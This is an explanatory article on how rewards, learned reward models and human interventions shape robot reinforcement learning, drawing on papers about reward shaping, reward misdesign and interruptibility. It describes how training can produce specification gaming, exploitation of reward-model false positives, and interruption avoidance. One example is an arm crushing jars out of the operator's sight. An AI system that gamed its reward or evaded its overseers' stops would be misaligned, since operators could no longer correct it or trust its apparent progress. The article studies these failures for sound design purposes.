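# How learned rewards and human corrections shape what a robot aims for and what it avoids

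## Robots that keep learning while people supervise them

Human-in-the-loop robot learning means putting a robot to work before it is fully reliable and using what happens on the job to improve it. The robot does most of the work alone, while a person watches, steps in when something goes wrong and then hands control back. Both the robot's attempts and the person's interventions go into the next round of training. The main reason for working this way is that a robot learning purely by trial and error would make its errors on real objects. *BEE* (2026), which presents a method for learning from human corrections, calls such free exploration far too costly on real robots. Working systems already learn this way, including the box-assembling model that Physical Intelligence describes in *π∗0.6* (2025).

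A robot arm might pack glass jars into cartons at the end of a conveyor belt while an operator stands a few metres away with a stop button and a hand controller that makes the arm follow her wrist. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes a real job like this one, in which a robot had to place an accessory bag in a package's remaining space. That robot ran on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. The jar-packing arm could run on one too.

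### States, actions, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a system through rewards, divides the arm's work into short steps. At each step the arm receives a *state* s, which consists of the camera image, the joint angles and the force on the gripper. It then picks an *action* a, such as moving the arm slightly or opening the gripper. One step later it receives a *reward* r, a single number, and enters a new state. The *policy* π is the rule that picks the action, and π(a | s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s.

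In their standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) use a pick-and-place robot arm as an example. The arm gets a reward of +1 for each object it puts in place and a small negative reward for jerky motion. They advise designers to specify in the reward what they want done, not how to do it. They also treat the reward as coming from outside the learner, even when the sensor that computes it sits on the arm, because a learner that could set its own reward would have no task.

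A *task reward* is reward for doing the job. An *intervention penalty* is negative reward the robot receives because a person intervened, regardless of what happened to the jars. Sutton and Barto briefly mention a similar case, in which a robot gets negative reward when somebody yells at it.

Training aims at the long-run sum of rewards, called the *return*. Later rewards usually count for less in it. A *discount* γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward by one more factor of γ for every step of delay:

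G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *Q-value* of an action, written Qπ(s, a), is the expected return G from taking action a in state s and then following policy π.

Suppose the arm holds a jar above a carton. It can let go at once. The jar then lands intact six times in ten, for an expected reward of 0.6, and the attempt is over. Or it can lower the jar first, a move that costs 0.1, and release it on the next step for a certain reward of 1. With γ = 0.9 the two Q-values are:

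Q(drop) = 0.6

Q(lower) = −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8

Dropping a jar earns more if only the next reward counts, but lowering it earns more over two steps if the second reward isn't discounted too heavily. With a discount of γ = 0.5, lowering is worth only −0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.4, and the best policy for the same arm and rewards is to drop its jars.

### Executed actions and the policy's own choices

The arm has to estimate its Q-values from a log of past steps, and the method of estimation starts to matter once a person interferes. Say the arm has just lowered a jar and arrived in a new state s′. To update the value of lowering, the learner needs a figure for what comes next. Sarsa, an *on-policy* method, uses the value of the action that the arm actually executed next. Q-learning, an *off-policy* method, uses the value of the best action available in s′ by its own current estimates, whether or not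 the arm executed it:

Sarsa's target: r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that came next

Q-learning's target: r + γ max Q(s′, a), the maximum over all actions a

Each method then moves its old estimate a little way towards its target.

Suppose a colleague reaches into the carton just as the jar comes down, and the operator halts the arm. The next executed action is "hold still", which is worth 0 if someone then takes the jar away by hand. Sarsa's target for lowering falls to −0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = −0.1. Q-learning's target stays at 0.8, because releasing the jar would still have been worth 1. If halts like this cut short half of all descents, Sarsa's estimate for lowering settles around 0.35, below the 0.6 for dropping, and the arm starts dropping jars even though nobody penalised it for anything. Sarsa's estimate is correct for a workplace where people keep interrupting the descent.

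Sarsa learns from the actions actually taken, including random ones, which is sometimes exactly right. In Sutton and Barto's example, a walker on a grid beside a cliff occasionally takes a random step. Q-learning comes to favour the shortest path, right along the edge, because its estimates assume no random steps later on. Sarsa's estimates include those steps, so it comes to favour a longer route away from the edge. That caution is useful when the robot's own errors cause the disturbance, but much less so when an operator causes it by doing her job.

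Q-learning's indifference to halts also depends on how they are recorded. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for safety problems, attributes this indifference to the case where the stop overrides the agent's action. If the packing arm's log instead showed "release" and then showed that the arm had stayed put, Q-learning would also lower the value it assigns to releasing. The same paper classes policy-gradient methods, another common family of learning algorithms, as on-policy, like Sarsa. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* that off-policy methods can also reuse old intervention data, which is a practical advantage because the data is expensive to collect.

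### What the operator can do, and what the robot can learn from it

Once the operator can override the arm, the behaviour on the factory floor belongs to the two of them. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, write the combined policy as a mixture:

π(a | s) = I(s) πH(a | s) + (1 − I(s)) πR(a | s)

Here I(s) is 1 when the human has control and 0 otherwise, πH is the human's policy, and πR is the robot's. An *intervention* is any moment when a person stops the robot or takes control of it. Training has two aims, a high reward for the robot's own policy and few interventions. Interventions differ a lot in how much they reveal.

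A *stop* only halts the arm. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret human signals as roughly sensible choices from a set of options. With an off button, the options are to press it or leave it alone, so pressing it is evidence that standing still for the rest of the run is better than what the arm was about to do. This single comparison doesn't show whether the arm was gripping too hard, heading for the wrong carton or about to hit somebody's hand.

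If the operator picks up the hand controller and places the jar herself, she gives a *correction*, an intervention that also indicates what the robot should do instead. *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the timing of a takeover, which points to the situation that prompted her to step in, from the motion, which gives a preferred way to continue. But the motion alone doesn't show which of its properties mattered. She may have tilted the jar to clear a flap of the carton, or only because her wrist was at an awkward angle. Her motion may not even be a good one. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports that people tend to intervene when progress stalls and that their corrective actions are often suboptimal. This is one reason *BEE* treats corrections as evidence rather than as actions to reproduce.

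She can also point out what was wrong by pushing the moving arm aside or by saying something. A push shifts the arm at one instant, so the robot has to work out how the rest of the path should change. If she says "keep the jar upright over the flap", she names the property that mattered, and the instruction still applies when the carton moves or the jar changes. But it contains no motor commands, so Bahety and colleagues combine words with the recorded motion. A robot can also take words too literally. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a person tells a robot not to go into the water, which it could obey by never moving. The robot can reasonably infer that the person wants it to move, because someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so.

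A robot can also learn from the times when its supervisor doesn't intervene. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) assumes that whatever the robot does while the expert leaves it alone is good enough, though not necessarily the best it could do. This presumes that the expert is watching.

### Avoiding the mistake, the task or the interruption

Suppose the arm crushes a jar in its gripper, the operator stops it, and the same thing happens several more times. Further training then makes the stops rarer. That could come about in very different ways:

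- The arm grips more softly and packs the jars whole. This is *mistake avoidance*, the lesson the operator meant to teach.
- The arm leaves the jars on the belt and packs only the tins. This is *task avoidance*: it escapes interventions by no longer attempting the job, or part of it.
- The arm goes on crushing jars, but behind the raised flap of the carton, where the operator can't see the gripper. This is *interruption avoidance*: interventions become less likely or less effective while the arm's conduct is no better.

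A chart of interventions per hour would show the same improvement in all of these cases. To tell them apart, someone has to count how many jars were packed into cartons and how many broke, and check that the stop button still works.

Task avoidance is possible because, as Pronovost and colleagues note, an intervention indicates that a behaviour should not continue without specifying what should happen instead. The robot can stop that behaviour in many ways, some of them useless. The operator's equipment probably matters. An operator with only a stop button has no way to signal that an idle arm should move, whereas one with a hand controller can drive the arm over to the jars, and often will if people do tend to step in when progress stalls.

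Ordinary training can teach a robot to avoid interruptions, without any cunning on its part. If stops reduce reward, crushing a jar out of sight has a higher Q-value than crushing it in view, and training favours the action with the higher Q-value. This can happen even without a penalty for being stopped. The Sarsa learner that began dropping its jars was avoiding halts that only cut off its reward. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, worry about learners that disable the button, though their own example is milder, a warehouse robot that stays indoors because people keep shutting it down outside. By the definitions above, that robot's behaviour is on the border between interruption avoidance and task avoidance. They call a learner *safely interruptible*, roughly, if it ends up neither seeking nor avoiding interruptions. If the operator finishes the difficult jars by hand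 and the arm still receives the reward, the arm can learn to seek interruptions by getting into trouble.

### A wrong reward and a wrongly learned goal

A robot arm that does the wrong thing skilfully may have been trained with a bad reward. For example, if it receives +1 whenever a sensor registers a closed lid, it can earn full reward by closing empty cartons all day. Researchers call it *specification gaming* when learned behaviour exploits a flaw in the specification that the designer did not foresee.

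A robot can also learn the wrong rule from a correct reward. Suppose an inspector opens every carton and gives the reward only if an unbroken jar sits in the free compartment, but in all the training cartons the free compartment is on the left. "Put the jar in the free compartment" and "put the jar on the left" then earn the same score, so the reward doesn't favour the intended rule. If the arm learns the second rule and a new supplier delivers cartons with the free compartment on the right, the arm will gently set a jar down on top of another jar.

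Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022, *Goal Misgeneralization*). *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls the reward used in training the *intended objective* and the reward that the behaviour now appears to maximise the *behavioural objective*. The failure requires a training environment varied enough to produce robust skills, and a stand-in for the reward that correlates with it during training but not later. A robot arm that merely fumbles unfamiliar cartons has a failure of capability instead. "Goal" here describes behaviour, and the definition that Shah and colleagues give does not require the network to represent a goal or desire to reach it.

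The right fix depends on the cause. More practice with the lid sensor will only make the arm quicker at closing empty cartons, so the designer has to change the reward. The inspector's reward was already correct, so changing it would achieve nothing. That arm needs training cartons with the free compartment in different places. Langosco and colleagues suggest adding this kind of variety to reduce the problem.

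An intervention penalty is harder to classify. It penalizes the robot for being stopped, while the operator cares about broken jars, so strictly it is the wrong reward from the start. As long as she sees every jar and stops the arm only for broken ones, stops and broken jars coincide and the flaw stays hidden. The flaw appears when she is tired, looks away, or stops the arm because a colleague has walked past.

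## Writing the task reward by hand

Before anyone can correct the packing arm, someone has to write down what counts as packing a jar. The simplest task reward is 1 when an unbroken jar stands in a free compartment and 0 at every other step. This reward stays close to what the operator wants, but an arm that starts by moving at random may never pack a jar. Every attempt then scores 0, and the learner can't tell a near miss from a wild swing. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, measured this problem in a simulated grid where an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Agents rewarded only at the goal succeeded in 2.3% of attempts at the end of training.

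Designers therefore add smaller rewards for steps along the way, such as lifting the jar or bringing it closer to the carton. This is called *reward shaping*. It can speed up learning a great deal, but the robot maximises the total reward, including these smaller rewards.

### Progress rewards and loops

Suppose a mobile robot earns 10 for reaching a loading dock, which ends the run, and 1 for every metre it moves closer. Moving away costs nothing. The robot can now step one metre forward, one metre back, and so on. It earns 1 on every other step, and with a discount of γ = 0.99 its return is:

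1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50

From five metres away, driving straight to the dock earns about 14.5 in total, with 4.9 for progress and 9.6 for arriving. Stepping back and forth is by far the best policy under this reward, so a better learning algorithm will only find it sooner.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes how Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the learner for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

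Charging the robot 1 for each metre it moves away almost closes the loop. Because of the discount, though, each +1 slightly outweighs the −1 that follows it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the exact form. The designer first chooses a *potential* Φ(s), a number for each state that expresses how promising it is, such as minus the distance to the dock. Each move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward:

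F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards along any route s₀, s₁, s₂, … with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the potential is bounded and the run continues indefinitely, the first of these terms shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

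The robot five metres from the dock has Φ(s₀) = −5, so its discounted shaping rewards should always add up to 5. A step forward earns 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04, and the step back earns 0.99 × (−5) + 4 = −0.95. Repeating these two steps forever earns a discounted total of exactly 5. Standing still forever earns 0.05 per step, which also adds up to 5 after discounting. Driving to the dock earns the same 5 plus the reward for arriving.

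Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that any addition without this form, other than one that rescales the whole reward, can make a worse policy earn the most reward unless the designer knows more about the environment.

### What the potential doesn't repair

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy under the task reward, even if that policy is bad. An arm rewarded for triggering a lid sensor will still learn to close empty cartons, and a good potential will help it learn this faster.

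The theorem also does not guarantee faster learning. Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential built into its initial Q-values. The potential is therefore a first guess at how good each state is, and the learner has to unlearn a poor guess. As Klassen points out, the ideal potential would be the optimal value of each state, but a designer who already knew those values would have little need to train the learner.

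The proof above also assumes a fixed potential, but Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee still holds if the potential changes during training, as long as each state's potential is taken at the time the robot visits it. The extra reward is then γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t), where t and t′ are the times of the two visits, and the sum cancels as before. Bonuses that change over time in other ways don't have this guarantee. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, surveys methods that revise the guidance during training, as value estimates improve or human feedback shifts, and describes the link between the speed of revision and the stability of the learner as unresolved. Keeping the guarantee while the guidance changes has mostly not been an issue in robotics because, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, the field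 has relied largely on ordinary shaping, which doesn't have the guarantee even when the bonus is fixed.

### When an attempt ends

The cancellation above assumes an endless run. But robots train in attempts of limited length, and if an attempt stops after H steps, the term γᴴΦ(s_H) remains in the return, as *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) shows. The final state depends on what the robot did, so this term can change which policy is best.

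Suppose the potential is 0 at the belt and 0.8 when the arm holds a jar above the carton. Releasing the jar ends the attempt in a state with potential 0 and earns a reward of 1 six times in ten. Ignoring the discount, releasing is worth 0.6 on average, while hovering until the time limit is worth 0.8 because the arm keeps the potential of its last position. The fix is to count the potential as zero in every final state, an idea that *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) credits to Grzes. Hovering then earns nothing, so the arm releases the jar.

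Ordinary per-step rewards cause similar trouble. An arm might get 0.1 for each step it holds a jar upright over the carton and 1 for releasing it, which ends the attempt. With γ = 0.99, holding the jar forever earns a discounted total of 10. Wang and colleagues warn that repeated bonuses like this favour long attempts and delayed endings.

A penalty per step pushes the other way. Suppose each step subtracts 0.1, careful placement takes twenty steps, and dropping the jar ends the attempt without further penalty. Placing the jar returns about 1 − 2 = −1, while dropping it at once returns −0.1, so a penalty meant only to make the arm hurry makes dropping the jar the best policy.

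### How large a penalty should be

Penalizing a robot for dropping jars is an obvious fix, but it is hard to judge whether the penalty is the right size just by looking at the number. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) offers a test that needs no training. The test compares a safe default with a gamble that can turn out well or badly, and finds the odds at which the reward values both equally.

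For a self-driving car, let a finished trip earn 1, a crash −c, and staying parked 0. If the car crashes with probability p, driving is worth more than parking when:

(1 − p) − pc > 0, that is, when p < 1/(1 + c)

With a reward of 1 and a crash penalty of 9, driving is still worthwhile at any crash risk below 10%. To rule out anything riskier than one crash in 10,000 trips, the penalty c has to be 9,999. For the packing arm, the outcomes to compare are a packed jar, a broken jar and a jar left on the belt.

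A penalty that large can also keep the car from driving. Early in training it may crash on one trip in a hundred, and driving is then worth 0.99 − 99.99 = −99. The car learns to stay parked, which is task avoidance without any human intervention. Penalizing it for standing still gets it moving, but also makes it accept a higher risk of crashing. If parking earns −1 instead of 0, the threshold rises to 2/(1 + c), so with c = 9 the car accepts a 20% risk. Knox and colleagues would rather start training from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true size as the driving improves.

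To apply the test to published research, they collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely. Only one of the ten described its training problem completely, so they mostly relied on help from the papers' authors. Nine gave enough detail to calculate returns. In seven of those, a car that drove halfway and then crashed scored higher than a car that stayed parked. This can happen when progress rewards from the first half of the trip outweigh the crash penalty, or when a parked car keeps losing points.

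The other two failed because they allowed too high a risk of crashing. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would have allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. One of the nine papers was about a racing video game, where crashing matters less, but this hardly changes the overall result.

Thirteen of the 19 papers also used shaping, for instance by rewarding cars for staying near the centre of the lane or penalising lane changes. A penalty on lane changes discourages the car from moving over when a pedestrian behaves unpredictably. Knox and colleagues studied eight of these papers closely, and in those eight nobody had stated which rewards measured performance on the task and which were hints, so a reader couldn't tell whether bad driving came from poor learning or from the reward.

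### How people arrive at their numbers

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum, trained a car with it, looked at the driving and adjusted the weights. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) examines what this process produces.

Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, had an hour to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, it becomes thirsty at random, and its score is the number of steps out of 200 on which it isn't hungry. The participants had to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

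Rewarding every step without hunger would have worked with all the available algorithms, but 97% of the participants added shaping. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the final reward functions led to the intended best policy. Only 47% did when they were in opposite corners, and the other 53% failed to encode the task.

The recordings of people thinking aloud suggest why. Most participants (83%) rated how good each situation was in itself, while only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. This ranking of situations is nearly sensible, but using it as a reward creates the same problem as with the robot at the loading dock. The best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, because the agent collects 0.3 at almost every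 step and avoids the walk to the food.

Participants also fitted their rewards too closely to the algorithm they were using. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had earlier discarded a reward that did much better with one of three standard algorithms. In a separate computer experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents learned from them. When they changed the discount from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the first, with a rank correlation of 0.07.

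*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found that more capable agents often score higher on a flawed reward and lower on the true goal, sometimes with a sudden drop once capability passes a threshold. This is a serious problem for anyone who tunes a reward on short runs and then trains for longer or with a bigger network, because a reward can look fine while the learner is still too weak to exploit it.

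### Checking a reward before training

One thing that has improved since these studies is that designers can get a score for a reward without training on it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person who knows the task looks at pairs of recorded attempts and says which is better. The reward function ranks the same pairs by their returns. If there are no ties, the coefficient is:

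(agreements − disagreements) / number of pairs

The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the operator ranks a packed jar first, a jar left on the belt second and a broken jar last. The reward gives 1 for packing, 0.5 for lifting and −0.3 for breaking. The packed jar scores 1.5, the untouched jar 0, and the broken jar 0.2, because the arm lifted it first. The reward orders two of the three pairs as the operator does and reverses the third, so the coefficient is 0.33. The reversed pair, the untouched and broken jars, shows where the mistake is. Potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged under the conditions of Ng's theorem.

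In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the coefficient on 11 practitioners who tuned eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Everyone could see the returns for each pair of attempts, but only six people also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, against 20% for the other five. With so few people, the size of the gap is very uncertain (the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points), but the direction is plausible. Tuning was still tedious, taking an average of 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without it. The coefficient also covers only the behaviour in the recordings. If no clip shows an arm hovering until time runs out, a reward that encourages hovering can still score highly.

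### Reward code written by language models

The bigger change is that language models now do much of the trial and error. The best-known system is Eureka, described in *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning. A language model reads a task description and the simulator's source code, then writes several reward functions as short programs. The system trains a policy on each, keeps the reward whose policy does best at the task, and sends the model a summary of the training so that it can write a better version. Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. The experts' rewards may have been easy to beat, though, given how poorly experts did in the grid world.

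The first drafts vary widely in quality. In one Eureka run on a button-pressing task, shown in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), eight rewards from the same model produced policies with success rates from 0% to 89%. Some rewards also repeat the old mistakes. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined Eureka's rewards on 20 robot-hand tasks and found that 21.2% gave no useful learning signal and 10.4% let the policy score highly while failing the task.

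Wang and colleagues treat such failures as bugs. They train briefly on a new reward and raise a warning if the average reward exceeds 0.5 while fewer than 20% of attempts succeed, a sign that the agent is collecting hints without finishing. The model then revises its code. In the key-and-door grid, this raised success from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6%. Simply giving the model a list of common failures also produced much of the gain, and in a matched comparison across three models and two tasks, the extra diagnosis had no statistically reliable benefit. The warning still takes little compute, so it can be used on any reward with a clear measure of success, whoever wrote it.

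*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six of these systems under equal conditions, with a recent model, Claude Opus 5, writing all the rewards. It tested 30 design choices separately, and only four clearly helped, all of them simple ones such as summarising the feedback. Most of the systems pick the winning reward by a task score that a person wrote, although one relies on a model's judgement of video frames. Human designers therefore mostly write the score instead of the reward, and scores can have loopholes too. On simulated humanoid tasks, nine of 67 trained policies reached at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, but two human raters found the movement in all nine unnatural. Scripted robots that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much reward. On another task, a robot arm scratching a patient's itch also passed 75%, but at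 one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

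## Scoring the robot with a learned reward model

A hand-written reward for the packing arm depends on whether an unbroken jar stands in a free compartment. A simulator stores this information, but on the factory floor the arm has only camera images, and nobody can write a rule for which combinations of pixels show an intact jar. Engineers can instead train a *reward model*, a network that takes the robot's behaviour as input and outputs the reward.

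### A classifier for a single task

The simplest reward model is a *success classifier*, which takes an image and outputs the probability that the task is complete. In *PAKT* (2026), a method for teaching robots precise jobs such as inserting a memory module, an operator steers the robot and holds down a button whenever it is in a successful state. Frames recorded with the button down become positive examples and the rest become negatives, giving about 1,500 positives and 3,000 negatives per task. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) labels its images similarly.

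The classifier's output then becomes the reward. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, describes a version that takes the logarithm:

r(s) = log p(success | s)

A state with p = 0.99 earns −0.01, and a state with p = 0.01 earns −4.6.

The policy can earn this reward without packing the jar, by producing an image that the classifier scores as a success. Such an error is called a *false positive*. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) describes how a policy can exploit these errors by reaching states unlike any in the training data. Ruling this out in advance would require negative examples from the entire state space, which nobody can collect.

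One partial remedy is to record near misses on purpose. PAKT's negatives include modules that sit crooked, are only half inserted or touch the wrong slot. For the packing arm, they might include a jar balanced on the carton's rim or a gripper blocking the camera's view of an empty compartment. In the 2019 paper, the user labels a modest number of states during training. SERL also describes an automatic remedy, which adds every state the policy visits to the training set as a negative and then updates the classifier. Some of those states will be real successes once the arm gets good, but real successes also appear among the positives. A state that the classifier mistakes for a success appears only among the negatives, so its score should fall.

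### Models that score many tasks

A jar classifier needs new labels before it can score any other task. General reward models avoid this by starting from a vision-language model (VLM), a large network pretrained on images and text, which can score how well a video matches a written instruction.

Most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations, so they contain few failures to learn from. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created failed examples from successful ones. They kept a video and changed its instruction, so that a clip of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short, so that the clips ended with the task half done. Together with real attempts that people had scored, these gave 45,072 training examples, each scored from 1 (no success) to 5 (every requirement met). They chose a progress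 scale because policies in simulation learned faster when a reward model scored progress than when it gave a yes-or-no label.

They tested the models on 2,831 videos whose scores a person had checked. The smaller of their two models was off by 1.45 points on average without the artificial failures and by 0.85 with them. The larger model had the lowest error of the 22 models tested, 0.67 points, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.69. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind designed for reasoning about robots, came eleventh with 0.91. The competing models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is little evidence of how the newest ones would do.

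Lee and colleagues then trained a real arm on two new tasks, using a score at the end of each attempt as the reward. On moving a toy monkey onto a towel, the starting policy succeeded in 5% of trials. Training raised this to 75% with rewards from a person, 50% with RoboReward and 10% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. On opening a drawer, success rose from 10% to 90%, 80% and 45% with the same rewards, in the same order. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the drawer gap between the person and RoboReward is just two trials. The gap between RoboReward and Gemini on the monkey task is harder to attribute to chance.

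Gemini made some crude errors. It gave 5 out of 5 for a drawer that stayed closed and 2 out of 5 for one that opened. It also gave full marks while the monkey still hung above the towel, and when asked to describe the clip, it reported a placement that the video did not clearly show.

RoboReward has false positives too. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) found that RoboReward often gave the maximum score when a robot picked up the wrong object. They trained their own model on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many real failures. Progress at each moment of a failed attempt is hard to judge, so they also trained the model to pick the better of two videos. Some pairs contained footage played backwards, to teach the model that progress can be undone. Robometer outputs progress and a probability of success for each frame. A real robot arm using its rewards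 went from 20% to 85% success on one task in at most 45 minutes, compared with 55% using RoboReward's rewards.

### How a score changes the policy

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) create training labels without human scoring. They take eleven evenly spaced frames from each demonstration and label them from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, assuming that later frames are closer to the goal. One drawback is that the demonstrator's fumbles also count as progress. They use these videos to train separate models for progress, completion and comparing two frames.

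The policy then practises while one of these models, which no longer changes, scores its camera images. A VLM is slow, so it scores only one frame every few steps, and the learner reuses that score until the next one arrives. The learner also keeps an estimate V(s) of the return it expects from each state. After each step it computes how much better or worse things went than expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

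Suppose the arm's estimate of future reward was 0.5, it received a score of 0.2, and its estimate is now 0.6. With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.2 + 0.54 − 0.5 = 0.24. The learning algorithm, PPO, adds up these differences over the following steps, giving later ones less weight. It makes the action more likely if the sum is positive and less likely if it is negative, and it limits the change from any single update. The calculation treats a false positive the same way as a real success.

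In simulation, all three of Wu and colleagues' rewards improved on a policy trained only by imitation, and the progress reward helped most. But a progress score at every step can reward hovering, just like the bonus for holding a jar upright. Liang and colleagues subtract 1 from the progress score at each step, so hovering at 0.8 gives a reward of −0.2 per step. The penalties stop when the model's success probability is high enough to end the attempt. This encourages the arm to finish quickly, but it also encourages the arm to reach states that the model mistakes for success.

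### Rising reward without success

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a policy using only the judgements of a general VLM. In the simulated task, Assemble-Nut, an arm has to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The VLM often reported success while the arm was still picking up the nut. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task.

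Their remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the VLM unchanged and rewrites its instruction before the policy starts training. They collect a few demonstrations, usually three, and cut each into clips that end at every possible moment, with a label for whether the task is complete by then. A second VLM sees examples of the first one's errors and proposes a more precise instruction. The procedure keeps the new version if it improves this score:

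share of failures recognised + 0.01 × share of successes recognised

The small weight makes avoiding false positives far more important than recognising every success. On a task of moving a can, false positives fell from 26.1% of unfinished clips to none, while the share of successes recognised fell from 100% to 68.8%. This can be a good trade. If the same rates applied to 100 early attempts, two of them successful, the old instruction would reward both successes and about 26 failures. The new one would reward one or two successes and no failures, so the robot might learn more slowly but would learn towards completing the task.

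With this weighting, the search can get stuck on an instruction that makes the VLM always answer "no", because that instruction already scores 1 out of a possible 1.01. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore repeat the search from different starting points and keep the best result.

On a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the rewritten instruction led to about the same success rate as a hand-defined success test, and a 20% higher rate than the original instruction after around 100 attempts. But expert demonstrations contain few of the mistakes that a learning policy makes. Clips that end before the lid is on can teach the VLM to withhold reward until the task is done, but they can't show whether it would also reward putting the lid on the wrong pot.

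### Opening the wrong drawer

People who use a reward model commonly check that it separates successes from failures and that the policy succeeds more often after training. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, found a failure that both checks miss. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. They took a policy that had learned by imitation and trained it further, using Robometer's success probability at the end of each attempt as the reward.

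Training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised *wrong-object failures*, in which the arm pulled the upper drawer further open and failed at the task, by 10.9 points. When the same starting policy was trained instead on the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures changed by 1.6 points, a difference small enough to be noise. Training on RoboReward produced the same problem as training on Robometer.

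They then ran the policies on a real Franka arm with a matching cabinet, without further training. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after Robometer training, though success also rose. The table compares the rewards, including a repaired one discussed below.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
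| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's measure | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Repaired Robometer | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Each row's real-arm figures come from 120 trials. The rate of wrong-object failures differs by 14.2 points between Robometer and the simulator's measure, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so the direction of the difference is fairly clear but its size is uncertain.

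Robometer still looked accurate on the starting policy's attempts. If someone picks one success and one failure at random, the success gets the higher score 85% of the time. But only 72 of the 424 failures involved the wrong drawer. Against the other 352, successes scored higher 91% of the time, and against the wrong-drawer runs only 54%, barely better than a coin toss. The weighted average hides this:

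0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

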